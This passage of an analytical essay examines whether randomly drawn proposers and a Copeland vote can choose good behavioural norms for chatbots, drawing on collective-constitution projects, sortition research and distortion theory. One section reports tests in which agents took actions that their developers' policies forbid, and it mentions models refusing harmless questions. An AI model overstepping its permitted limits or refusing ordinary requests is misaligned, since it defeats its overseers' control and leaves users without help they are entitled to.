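At the time, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, and Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the filter would not bias the sample much. If the filter admitted 58% of adults and the sample was otherwise random, ρ would be about 1.7, which again requires one extra proposer at c = 22. But the same people also voted, and with t = 0.58 the bound on the social cost rises to about 15μ + 2X.

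Anyone in the sample could propose a principle after voting on 30 statements by other people. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers added 21 of their own as examples. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or off-topic statements, which left 275. The average participant voted on 34, or about one in eight. With a thousand potential proposers, hardly anyone could read the whole ballot, which is a practical argument for drawing only a few proposers.

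The researchers did not use head-to-head majorities. They sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The score multiplies the two groups' shares of support, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.54, while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public's constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. Multiplying the shares protects a small group from a large one, which the Copeland rule does not do, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover this score. People may also use different standards when they vote to agree or disagree, since one person may agree with everything tolerable and another only with favourites. Frank and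 Peters note that simple approval strategies that ignore other voters' preferences, such as approving one's top three, can have unlimited distortion.

The result was an experimental model, which the researchers compared with one trained on Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI has since run a larger international exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. A third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, and each participant ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 of them. A researcher or a reasoning model, rather than the participants, then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check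 the final proposals with the participants, so the adopted text would not have been their choice even if the sample had been perfect.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular worldwide consultations called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. The recruitment company Prolific filled places in proportion to each region's share of the world's population. Where people were easy to reach, it also balanced the sample by sex and country. Elsewhere it admitted people from any country in the region, first come, first served, which favours people who are often online. Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations, but the participants did not choose a norm.

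A November 2025 forum on AI agents was also advisory. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Six companies were involved, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants wanted, for example, to approve an agent's high-risk actions before it completes them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the results as feedback that helps companies understand what people expect.

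*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly that a Swiss university organised in November 2025. Forty residents of the French-speaking region met for four days and wrote 20 proposals, such as a federal office for AI and a label for works made by humans. They settled some choices by voting in full session. Nobody outside the assembly voted, and the proposals serve as a basis for later academic and political debate.

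| Project | Who wrote the options | Who compared them | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults, after researchers' examples | The same people, 34 statements each on average | Researchers, by a formula |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI's internal review |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Organisers | 503 people in two countries | Participating companies |
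| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 members | The same 40 | Political and other institutions |

None of these projects combined a small random draw of proposers with a vote by the affected public, and none obliged a company to apply the result to its products. A law review article, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about Claude's constitution, which leaves final authority with Anthropic.

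Some smaller groups did get models that followed their rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes how Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and people returning from long prison terms each wrote a constitution by group-aware consensus. The groups' members often didn't use the resulting chatbots much, because anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that collective rules matter more where individuals can't opt out, as when a school district gives thousands of pupils the same AI tutor.

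### Who answers an invitation, and what weighting can repair

Citizens' assemblies have the most experience with random invitations, and most people they invite decline. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives response rates from 4% for demanding assemblies to 30% in exceptional cases, with an average of 15%. Bürgerrat's *How sortition works* describes a German assembly whose organisers expected a 3% response rate and so planned to write to 5,333 people to fill 160 seats. The organisers of a Swiss assembly wrote to 7,000 random addresses. They received 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 people volunteered.

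If the 2.5% who volunteered were a random 2.5%, the guarantee would be just as strong. In the worst case, ρ would be about 40 for a draw from these volunteers, and the bound would start at a cost ratio of 88. The truth is probably much closer to the first case, but the volunteers were not a random subset. Compared with everyone who returned the questionnaire, they were more often from the canton of Vaud (26.6% against 17.3%), more often had a degree (49.2% against 44.0%) and less often placed themselves on the right (6.8% against 11.2%). Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?* that members of such panels also tend to be more engaged with politics than the average person.

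Even the first list can miss people. Britain and the United States have no population register, so organisers there use postal lists. These under-represent rural areas and non-English-speaking households, among others, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025).

Organisers usually correct for this in a second stage. As *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains, they select the panel from the volunteers so that it meets quotas, for instance for age and education. The Swiss organisers used a weighted lottery. In the final panel, 37.5% had a degree and 8.1% placed themselves on the right, so the correction overshot on education and fell short on politics.

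The theorem requires everyone in the population to have the same chance of selection, so volunteers must have unequal chances when groups volunteer at different rates. If 2% of one group volunteer and 10% of another do, each volunteer from the first group needs five times the chance of each volunteer from the second. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that a panel cannot correct a skewed pool and also give every volunteer the same chance. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, designed a lottery that comes close to equal chances for the population while meeting quotas. The lottery depends on how likely each volunteer was to take part, which nobody can observe, so they estimate it from the volunteers' characteristics and public survey data.

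The same idea could help the final vote. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the voter's probability of taking part restores the central group's expected share of the total. But weighting can't make up for people who never respond, and the probabilities can only be estimated from traits that the organisers have recorded.

This second limit is serious for AI norms. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose which of two hypothetical members would represent them better. They gave much more weight to political views and opinions about the issue than to demographic traits. In the climate example, quotas on related traits could not fully replace a quota on concern about climate change. The corresponding trait for a chatbot norm is a person's attitude to AI. In the Swiss questionnaire, 37% were positive about AI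 and 31% were negative, but the EPFL AI Center does not list this attitude among the selection criteria.

A panel can also stop being representative after the draw. In the 25 assemblies studied in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), young people, racial minorities and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. The Swiss members, on average, viewed AI more favourably after the four days than before. They may have been right to change their minds, but they no longer matched the public they came from. Having a fresh random sample cast the final vote would avoid this problem.

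### Proposals that copy one another

Equal chances of selection are not enough if one proposer's answer depends on another's, because a like-minded friend gives the organisers no new chance of finding someone close to the optimum. If twenty proposers form two circles of such friends, the effective k is 2, and at c = 22 the limit on the failure probability stays at 2.4% however many friends join. The German organisers capped invitations at 2% of a municipality's population so that a family or circle of friends would not represent the place by chance.

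The effect of a campaign depends on when it reaches people. Suppose that before the draw, an advocacy group persuades a share p of the population to propose its text instead of their own favourite. The draws are still independent, and the result can be bad only if every proposer is either persuaded or far from the optimum, so the chance of a ratio above c is at most (p + 2/(c − 9))^k. If the group has persuaded 20% of the public, the organisers need five proposers at c = 22 instead of three.

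A campaign that finds the proposers after the draw is more dangerous. If it has a 5% chance of winning over the whole group, the risk of a ballot containing only its text is at least 5%, however large the group is. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping the names secret until all the proposals are in. With an open call for proposals, a campaign can fill as many places as it has supporters, and only the places it doesn't fill count towards k.

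Simulated participants have the same weakness. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, because even deliberation with AI assistance takes more time than most people have. A company could go further and ask a language model to play a thousand people with different backgrounds. This would be cheap, but all thousand would come from one model. If the model misunderstands what religious users want from a chatbot, for instance, every simulated believer will probably reflect that mistake, and generating more of them won't correct it. The Collective Intelligence Project has begun to test whether such "digital twins" reproduce, distort or erase the real views of demographic groups.

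A few real people are enough to contain this risk in the proposal step. The limit on the winner's cost holds for any ballot that includes the closest real proposer's norm, so three randomly drawn people give the same protection at c = 22 even if a thousand simulated proposals are added to theirs. There is no equally easy remedy if simulated people also vote. An error they share could then move most of the votes in the same direction, as a badly biased turnout would.

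## Second premise: each person can name and compare whole norms

The theorem assumes that each proposer names their favourite among all possible norms and that every voter answers each head-to-head comparison honestly. No proposer can consider every possible norm, because there is no limit to the norms someone could write. Voters also misread texts, answer carelessly or vote tactically. But the proof by Fain and colleagues doesn't require perfect answers, and its inequalities show how much of the guarantee still holds when people make ordinary mistakes.

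### Mistakes by proposers and voters

Many people have no favourite norm for chatbots until someone asks them, and those who know what they want may write a norm that doesn't match it. Someone who wants a chatbot to describe the warning signs of shoplifting, but not the techniques, might write "never help with theft". A model that follows this text might refuse to tell a shopkeeper what the warning signs are.

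The proof doesn't need a true favourite. It needs a norm that the proposer likes at least as much as the optimum O. Suppose a proposer misses even this, and call the extra cost of the proposed norm to that person, compared with O, the shortfall. A proposer at distance X from O then puts a norm on the ballot that is at most 2X plus the shortfall away from O. If the shortfall averages hμ and the proposers make their mistakes independently, the argument for the sharper bound gives

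P(cost ratio > c) ≤ ((2 + h)/(c − 9))^k, for c above 11 + h

The following figures are derived from the published inequalities and are not results in the paper. For a 1% risk at c = 22, the organisers need three proposers if h is 0, four if h is 1 or 2, and six if h is 4. They can therefore tolerate even clumsy proposals by adding a few proposers, as long as the proposers don't all make the same mistake.

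Mistakes in the final vote cost more. Suppose that in each contest, up to a share f of the voters choose the norm they like less, by accident or on purpose. The central group in the proof then has to contain more than 1/2 + f of all people, so that enough honest central voters remain. Its radius grows from 2μ to 2μ/(1 − 2f), and

SC(W) ≤ μ + 8μ/(1 − 2f) + 2X

The limit is 11μ + 2X with 10% wrong votes, 17μ + 2X with 25%, and 41μ + 2X with 40%. As with low turnout, extra proposers don't help.

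This calculation allows for wrong votes falling where they do the most harm. Real mistakes are more likely when two norms are almost equally good, which is also when mistakes matter less. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) models voters whose errors depend on the ratio of their distances to the two options. In one version, when one option is twice as far from a voter as the other, the voter ranks the farther one higher one time in five. The distortion of the Copeland rule in a large election is then at most 2, compared with 5 when nobody errs, because the errors carry some information about how strongly people feel.

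Random dictatorship does worse under the same errors. Its distortion is at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 with m options, which is 6 for 101 options and 51 for 10,001. The longer the list, the more likely it is that a poor option is ranked first by mistake. Someone who writes a norm from scratch doesn't search a list, so these figures may overstate the danger for proposers. Still, they suggest that the procedure is more vulnerable to errors when people choose a favourite from a huge set than when they compare a few finished texts.

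### Norms drafted by a language model

Proposers could get help with the writing, or a language model could draft the whole ballot from what people have said about their views. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for the second approach in *Generative Social Choice*. They point out that the Brexit referendum offered two options, so voters could not choose an intermediate one even if more people would have supported it. A model can write options that nobody has proposed.

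The method produces a slate of k statements. It uses the model both to predict how a given person would rate any statement and to write the statement that a given number of people in a group would rate highest. For a slate of five, the model looks for the statement that best satisfies some fifth of the participants, judged by the lowest rating any of them would give it. Those people leave the pool, and the model repeats the search with the rest.

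Fish and colleagues proved that with perfect answers to both tasks, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. The method matches an equal number of people to each statement in the slate. The condition then guarantees that no group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while each rates their own matched statement below that level. The other statement can be any possible statement, whether or not anyone has written it.

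This condition would let the procedure guarantee a result without relying on a lottery. The following derivation is in neither paper, and it assumes that everyone's ratings reflect distances on a common scale. By Markov's inequality, more than a fifth of people are within 1.25μ of O. With a slate of five, at least one of them must have a matched statement within 1.25μ of their own position, so that statement is within 2.5μ of O. If everyone votes on the slate under the Copeland rule, the winner's social cost is at most 9μ + 2.5μ = 11.5μ in every run.

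*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how a model's errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most β, and the statements the model writes fall short of the requested rating by at most δ. People in a neglected group can then be worse off than the condition allows by up to 2β + δ. No method that relies on equally inaccurate answers can guarantee a smaller shortfall. If the model also finds statements with only 80% of the possible support, a group must be 25% larger before it has a claim.

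In the vote, the rating error adds to the limit, which becomes 11.5μ + 2β + δ, where β and δ are in units of cost. A longer slate hardly helps, because the error stays the same. With random human proposers, though, independent mistakes matter less as k grows.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a survey of 100 Americans about abortion. The model predicted ratings on a seven-point scale with an average error of 0.93 points. When a person had rated two statements differently, it put them in the right order 87.4% of the time. But the theorem depends on the largest error, which can't be determined from the average. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o comes without guarantees and that its answers can be biased or depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o also did poorly at finding groups of people who might agree, so both teams used separate clustering software for that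 step.

In a fresh sample of 100 people, 84 felt that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". However, each person rated the best fit among five statements, and a public norm has to be the same for all five groups.

The amount of text a model can read at once is another limit. If a model builds a slate of five statements for 100 people but reads the views of only 16 at a time, it can miss every widely popular statement, because it may always find one that suits just those 16. This can happen only if there are implausibly many statements tailored to small groups. Fish and colleagues showed that if opinions have a simpler structure, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

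A drafting model is most useful for adding proposals to the ballot. In the earlier example of ten moral traditions, nobody proposes the neutral summary, although 90% of people prefer it to any given tradition. A model could write it, and the Copeland rule would elect it, though Plurality Veto might not. As with simulated proposals, the guarantee still holds as long as the random proposers' own texts stay on the ballot. If the model's drafts replace those texts, the risk no longer falls exponentially.

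### Many norms in one document

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) divides OpenAI's Model Spec into 225 separately testable clauses. If each clause were only a yes-or-no choice, there would be about 5 × 10^67 possible versions of the spec. The theorem holds for any number of norms, but a proposer would have to settle all 225 questions, and a voter would have to compare the resulting versions.

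Voting on each clause separately is easier, but it can produce a document that everybody dislikes. Suppose Ann wants a chatbot to add a health warning to business plans for tobacco companies, Bob wants it to withhold shoplifting methods, and Cleo wants it to stay neutral on abortion even when a user asks it to take a side. Each person's dissatisfaction is 3 if their own rule is missing, plus 1 for each of the other two rules that the document includes.

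| Document | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warning only | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Warning and withholding | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 |
| All three rules | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In separate votes, each rule loses by two to one, so the document ends up with none. But all three people prefer the document with all three rules, because each would accept two small annoyances to get the rule they care about. Separate votes don't allow that trade.

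A vote on whole documents allows the bargain if somebody proposes it. If Ann, Bob and Cleo each propose only their own rule, the three documents tie, and each has a social cost of 2.67. A fourth document with all three rules beats each of the others by two to one and wins. It would still lose to a document that drops one person's rule. For example, Ann and Bob both prefer the version without Cleo's.

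The conflict arises because the three people give the rules different weights. If everyone weighted the rules alike and their costs simply added up, separate majority votes would always produce the document with the lowest social cost. Boehmer and colleagues assume equal weights in a simulation where statements are positions on five issues, so the conflict can't arise there. Different weights also break the triangle inequality in this example, which is a difficulty for the third premise.

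When costs add up across clauses and behave like distances within each clause, voting on each clause separately keeps the guarantee. If no clause has a cost ratio above c, neither does the whole document. The chances of failure also add up, so at c = 22 the organisers would need six proposers per clause instead of three to keep the total risk for 225 clauses below 1%. They would need 1,350 proposers, each answering one short question, and every voter would have to vote in 225 contests.

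Comparing whole documents is also hard for voters. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude, and describes the text as optimised for precision over accessibility. People choosing between two such documents might read summaries instead, or look only at the one clause they care about. A sensible compromise is to have people vote on small groups of norms that they would want to trade off against each other, such as all the rules about political topics.

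### Near-duplicates on the ballot

Two proposers who want the same thing rarely write the same sentence, so the ballot may contain several versions of one idea. This is more likely if proposers ask a chatbot to polish their text, because a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

Near-duplicates can change which norm wins under the Copeland rule. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a tie-break decides. Now someone also proposes A*, a rewording of A. People are evenly split between the two wordings but treat them alike in every other contest. C has two wins, against A and A*, and every other norm has one. C wins outright because A had more proposers.

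So anyone who supports C has a reason to submit another version of A. But this works only when there is a cycle. If one norm beats all the others, rewordings of its rivals can't defeat it, and a rewording of the norm itself can at worst replace it with something almost identical.

The tail guarantee holds in either case. The proof requires only that the winner at least tie with every other norm, directly or through one norm in between, and copies don't change that. In the example, copies could change which of A, B and C wins, but not the limit on how bad the winner can be.

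Organisers might want to merge near-duplicates to give voters less to read. If the merged text differs from the closest proposer's text by a small distance, the limit on the winner's social cost rises by that distance. The greater risk is that organisers who decide what counts as a duplicate could use merging to remove a norm they dislike. Asking the proposers to approve the merged wording would reduce this risk.

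### Proposing to win

A proposer who expects their true favourite to lose may propose something else. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, studied this incentive in a related procedure. In each round, a randomly drawn person proposes an option, and everyone votes between it and the winner of the previous round. Only the winner of the final round takes effect.

They found that in every round except the last, most proposers do best by proposing the median position, the one with half the population on each side. For example, a chatbot norm might lie on a line from refusal at 0 to a full answer at 1, with people spread evenly along it. A person at 0.2 could propose 0.2 in the first of two rounds. But if that option wins, the last proposer might be someone at 0.9, who could propose 0.8 and win a majority. Proposing 0.5 prevents this, because no other option can beat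 the median in a majority vote. If a person's loss is the square of their distance from the final winner, the person at 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.144 from proposing 0.2 and a certain loss of 0.09 from proposing 0.5.

The exceptions are people at the far end of a lopsided distribution, who may propose their own position when the current option is also extreme. Even so, the median wins within six rounds with a probability above 96.8%. The last proposer faces no later round, so they propose the option closest to their own position that can win.

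These results rest on the strong assumptions that all options lie on one line, everyone knows how opinions are distributed, the population is so large that no single vote matters, and opinions are not too lopsided. They also depend on the squared loss. If the loss for the person at 0.2 were equal to distance instead, both proposals would have an expected loss of 0.3, and that person would have no reason to moderate. A rulebook with many clauses can't be placed on one line, and hardly anyone knows what the median person thinks about chatbots. Gersbach and Valkanova expect that proposers would still moderate if they had to guess the median, but they haven't proved it.

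A similar incentive exists when all proposals appear on one ballot. On the same line, the proposal closest to the median wins. The person at 0.2 wants the winning norm to be as close as possible to their own position, on average. If the other proposers are honest, a short calculation shows that this person does best by proposing 0.25 against one rival, 0.33 against two and 0.46 against eleven.

The theorem still holds when proposers moderate in this way. The proof requires only that the proposer prefer their proposal to the optimum. On this line the optimum is the median, 0.5, and the person at 0.2 prefers 0.33 to it. If a proposer named the optimum, the guarantee would be stronger.

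The theorem's guarantee weakens when people submit proposals they like less than the optimum, such as a rewording of a rival norm that is meant to help a third. If a share f of the public would submit such decoys, the bound for a persuaded public applies with f in place of p, and the chance of a ratio above c is at most (f + 2/(c − 9))^k. Each person can make only one proposal, so anyone who submits a decoy gives up the chance to put a favourite on the ballot. This probably keeps f small unless a campaign coordinates the proposers.

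However, the successive votes in Gersbach and Valkanova's procedure would be a poor substitute for a joint ballot. Fujii, Oh and Sakaue (2026) proved in *Stay or Switch?* that when a majority repeatedly chooses between the current winner and one newcomer, the distortion can reach 2T − 1 after T options. With twelve options that is 23, compared with 5 for a single Copeland vote on all twelve. In their worst case, half the people are at 0 and half at 1, and the options appear at 0, 2, −2, 4, −4 and so on. In each vote, one half finds the two options equally good and chooses the newcomer, and one extra voter completes the majority. The winner moves farther from the voters each time, and no later vote includes the first option. On a joint ballot, the proof's limit of two contests rules out this drift.

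### The written norm and the model's behaviour

People vote on a text, but how each person is affected depends on what the model does. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution, and tests have found a measurable gap between the two.

Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, which a language model graded. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution that the scores don't reflect how important a clause is or how often it matters in real use, and that the prompts are simple and don't try to trick the model. *SpecEval* (2025) compares models with their own developers' published rules, also using language models as judges. Anthropic's models followed their rules most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. Anthropic has since reported,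 in its assessment of the newer Claude Opus 5, that the model scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution.

Agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can do much worse. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests in which every model took actions that its developer's usage policy forbids. The rate ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and was above 50% for nine of the sixteen models. These policies mainly tell customers what they may do with a model, so the tests are only indirect evidence about norms written for the model itself.

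Even a model that follows the text may surprise the people who voted for that text, because it leaves many cases open. Anthropic gave twelve leading models scenarios in which two values conflict, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and found many cases where the models behaved differently from one another. Voters who read the same sentence may differ just as much in what they expect from it.

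To see what this does to the guarantee, let G be the largest distance between the behaviour that voters expect from a text and the behaviour it produces. The theorem then applies to the expected behaviour. Let μ now be the social cost of the best actual behaviour that any text would produce. The voters' expected cost for that text is at most μ + G, and the winner's actual cost is at most G above its expected cost. So if the ratio of expected costs is at most c,

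actual social cost of W ≤ c(μ + G) + G = cμ + (c + 1)G

At c = 22, a gap of 0.1μ raises the limit from 22μ to 24.3μ, and a gap as large as μ raises it to 45μ. Drawing more proposers makes a ratio above c less likely but does not change G.

Rare failures can account for most of the average social cost. Suppose the best possible norm has a social cost of μ, and a model follows it in 87% of conversations but behaves in the rest in a way that has a social cost of 10μ. The average is 0.87μ + 1.3μ, or about 2.2μ. If the social cost of the failures is 100μ, the average is almost 14μ, which is worse than the ratio at which the published bound begins. Even a one-in-a-million limit on the risk of choosing a bad norm is of little use if nobody knows how the model will behave. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications.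 A body holding a vote would need this information for each norm on the ballot, because some norms may be much harder to train into a model than others.

A short ballot allows a more direct remedy. With three to twelve proposals, a company could give a model each text in turn, ask every version the same questions and let people vote on the replies. They would then be voting on behaviour, at least in the cases shown. The gap would remain only in the proposals, where it acts like any other shortfall between what a proposer wanted and what the text delivers. There, more proposers do reduce the risk if the gaps are independent. A fault that appears under every text, such as a habit of refusing harmless questions, would also raise μ, so the cost ratio could be close to 1 even if the model served everyone badly.

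## Third premise: costs behave like distances

The proof needs the triangle inequality to turn one central voter's preference into a limit on everybody's costs. Fain and colleagues intend the assumption for choices where the distance between options has an objective meaning, and they consider participatory budgeting a plausible case. The difference between two city budgets can be measured in money, but two norms for a chatbot usually have no such common measure, so the premise is easier to judge as a claim about people's complaints.

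### What the premise implies about people

For any persons i and j and any norms a and b, the triangle inequality implies, as explained earlier, that

d(i, a) ≤ d(i, b) + d(j, b) + d(j, a)

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2016), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, proved that the premise requires only this four-term inequality. If nobody's costs are negative and the inequality holds for every pair of people and every pair of norms, then some metric produces exactly those costs. They construct it by setting the distance between two norms to the largest difference between the two costs for any one person. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, starts from the four-term inequality and treats distances between two norms, or between two people, as irrelevant. So one can accept the premise without believing in a "space" of norms.

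Moving one term to the left makes its meaning clearer:

d(i, a) − d(i, b) ≤ d(j, a) + d(j, b)

The left side is how strongly person i prefers b to a, and the right side is person j's total complaint about the two norms. So the strongest preference anyone has between two norms can't exceed the smallest total complaint anyone has about them. If one person is content with either norm, nobody else can care much which one wins.

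This premise is hard to believe for a norm about religious satire. Suppose that under an open norm, a chatbot writes satire about any religion, including its sacred figures. Under a restrained norm, it jokes about clergy and institutions but leaves sacred figures alone. A devout user has cost 1 for the open norm and cost 0 for the restrained one. Another user, Ben, has never asked a chatbot for religious satire and never will. His cost is 0 for the open norm and 0.0001 for the restrained one, because he mildly dislikes restrictions. These costs violate the four-term inequality, which would require 1 to be at most 0.0001.

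A metric allows a person to be indifferent between two norms, but if the norms are at distance 1 from each other, that person must have a cost of at least 0.5 for each. The person in the middle of the shopkeeper's example is in this position between refusal and a full answer, and is unhappy with both, whereas Ben doesn't care. The premise rules out people like Ben if anybody else cares a lot, and there are probably many people like Ben for most specialised chatbot norms.

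The bargain between Ann, Bob and Cleo over three rules fails the same test, because Bob cares a lot about a rule that Ann hardly notices. Bob's cost is 4 for the document with only Ann's tobacco warning and 1 for the document that also withholds shoplifting methods, so his preference has strength 3. Ann's costs for the same documents are 0 and 1, which add up to only 1.

### A small minority that cares a great deal

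Now let 99% of people have Ben's costs and 1% have the devout user's.

| | Open norm | Restrained norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each of the 99% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Cost to each of the 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Social cost | 0.01 | 0.000099 |

The restrained norm is the optimum, and the open norm has a cost ratio of about 101. But the open norm is on the ballot unless every proposer comes from the 1%, and whenever it is on the ballot, it wins the final vote by 99 to 1. The table compares the chance that the open norm wins with the limits that would apply if the costs formed a metric.

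| Proposers | Chance of a ratio above 100 in this example | Published limit under a metric | Sharper limit under a metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.13% | 0.001% |

Adding proposers makes a very bad result exponentially unlikely when costs form a metric, but more likely in this case, because the group avoids that result only if the draw includes no one from the majority.

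The error in the proof is the step from the majority's costs to the distance between the norms. If all the proposers come from the 99%, the closest proposer has a cost of 0.0001 under the optimum and 0 under the open norm. By the proof's reasoning, the two norms are then almost the same, and nobody can be much worse off under one than under the other. The proof's limit on the winner's social cost, 9μ + 2X, is about 0.0011, but the actual social cost is 0.01.

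The devout users' strong preference would fit a metric only if Ben were much less content. His two costs would have to add up to at least 1, for instance 0.49995 for the open norm and 0.50005 for the restrained one. The ballots would not change, so the open norm would still win, but its cost ratio would be only 1.02. Everybody would then have a substantial complaint about either norm, and the minority's extra complaint would add little to the average. A norm's share of the vote limits its social cost relative to its rival's under a metric, but without one even a 99% majority sets no limit.

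Shrinking the 0.0001 raises the ratio of 101 without limit. Sun and Zhu show this with two voters. The first has cost 0 for option 1 and a tiny cost ε for option 2, while the second has cost 1 for option 1 and cost 0 for option 2. A rule that picks option 1 has a cost ratio of 1/ε. If the rule picks option 2, swapping the ε and the 1 gives the same ratio. A lottery doesn't help, because it must give one of the options a chance of at least one half, and that option could be the bad one. With unrestricted costs, every method that uses only rankings therefore has infinite distortion and can't guarantee a failure chance below one half, whatever the limit c on the cost ratio.

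Some models don't need a metric because they use another measure, such as average utility in Alipour and Goyal's model. If utility is 1 minus cost, average utility is 0.99 under the open norm and 0.9999 under the restrained norm, a ratio of only 1.01. A severe harm to one person in a hundred hardly affects this measure.

The random errors in their model would also change the result of the vote. If the reliability parameter β is 10, people like Ben choose the open norm only about 50.02% of the time, while devout users almost always choose the restrained one. The open norm then gets about 49.5% of the vote and loses. By the same calculation, the restrained norm wins a large election for any β below about 200. This result requires people who barely care to vote almost at random. If they follow their slightest preference, the majority wins again. For such error-free voting, Alipour and Goyal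 cite a proof that the Copeland rule has unlimited distortion even when each person's utilities must add up to 1.

### Why the ballots can't test the premise

Every possible set of rankings fits some metric. We can give each person a cost between 1 and 3 for every norm, with lower costs for the norms they rank higher. No cost is above 3, and any three costs add up to at least 3, so the four-term inequality always holds.

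*The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, 2024) gives a construction that places people and options at points in space. Each option gets its own axis, so three norms A, B and C are at (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). A person who ranks them in the order A, B, C is at (2, 1, 0). If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, this person is 4 from A, 5 from B and 6 from C. The same method works for every ranking and any number of norms, so even the earlier majority cycle among A, B and C fits a metric.

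*Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) proves that, for a family of distance measures including straight-line distance, such a space needs no more dimensions than there are voters. One dimension fewer than the number of options is also enough.

Organisers who see a result of 99 to 1 therefore can't tell whether the winner's cost ratio is 1.02 or 101. To test the premise, they would have to ask people how bad each of two norms would be for them. One person who minds neither norm and another who finds only one of them intolerable would be enough to refute it. But the answers would need a common scale, which rankings were meant to avoid.

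### Whether opinions fit a map with few dimensions

Economists and political scientists often make a narrower assumption that can be tested. They place voters and options on a line, in a plane or in three-dimensional space, and assume that each voter prefers whichever option is closer in a straight line. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) suggests that the axes could stand for political issues or ideological dimensions.

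Such a map allows only a small share of the possible rankings. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways if there is no restriction. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025) cites a formula that limits this to at most 46 rankings when the options lie on a line and at most 916 when they lie in a plane.

Dvořák and colleagues cite earlier work showing that at least 91.5% of the datasets in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, don't fit a plane exactly. Their own faster tests reduced the number of undecided datasets from 343 to 60. One of these tests looks for a pattern of three voters and eight options, one of which is central. For each of the seven possible groups of these voters, there is an option that all its members and no other voter prefer to the central one. In a plane, a straight line would have to separate each group from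 the central option and any other voters. But straight lines can't divide four points in a plane in every possible way, so at least one of the seven options can't be placed. This test and one based on the outermost voters are enough to rule out a plane for most real datasets.

Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, found that randomly generated rankings almost never fit on a map with few dimensions compared with the numbers of people and options. Their argument uses cycles, in which k people rank k options in rotated versions of the same order. Such a cycle needs a map with at least k − 1 dimensions, so the cycle of three norms can't fit on a line. Random rankings are a harsh test because real opinions resemble one another. But Thorburn and colleagues cite evidence that real voting data are also inconsistent with the straight-line model, and Zeitlin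 and Coupette cite several more studies that found a poor fit, even in politics.

Other evidence is more favourable. Lassota and colleagues point out that a few dimensions often suffice in practice, citing German electoral data as an example. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) compares PrefLib's elections with artificial ones. Most of the real elections fall between three artificial types: those where people and options are random points in a space of 2 to 10 dimensions, those where voters deviate at random from a shared ranking, and those where voters tend to copy one another. Many real elections also fall in a region that none of the artificial types covers.

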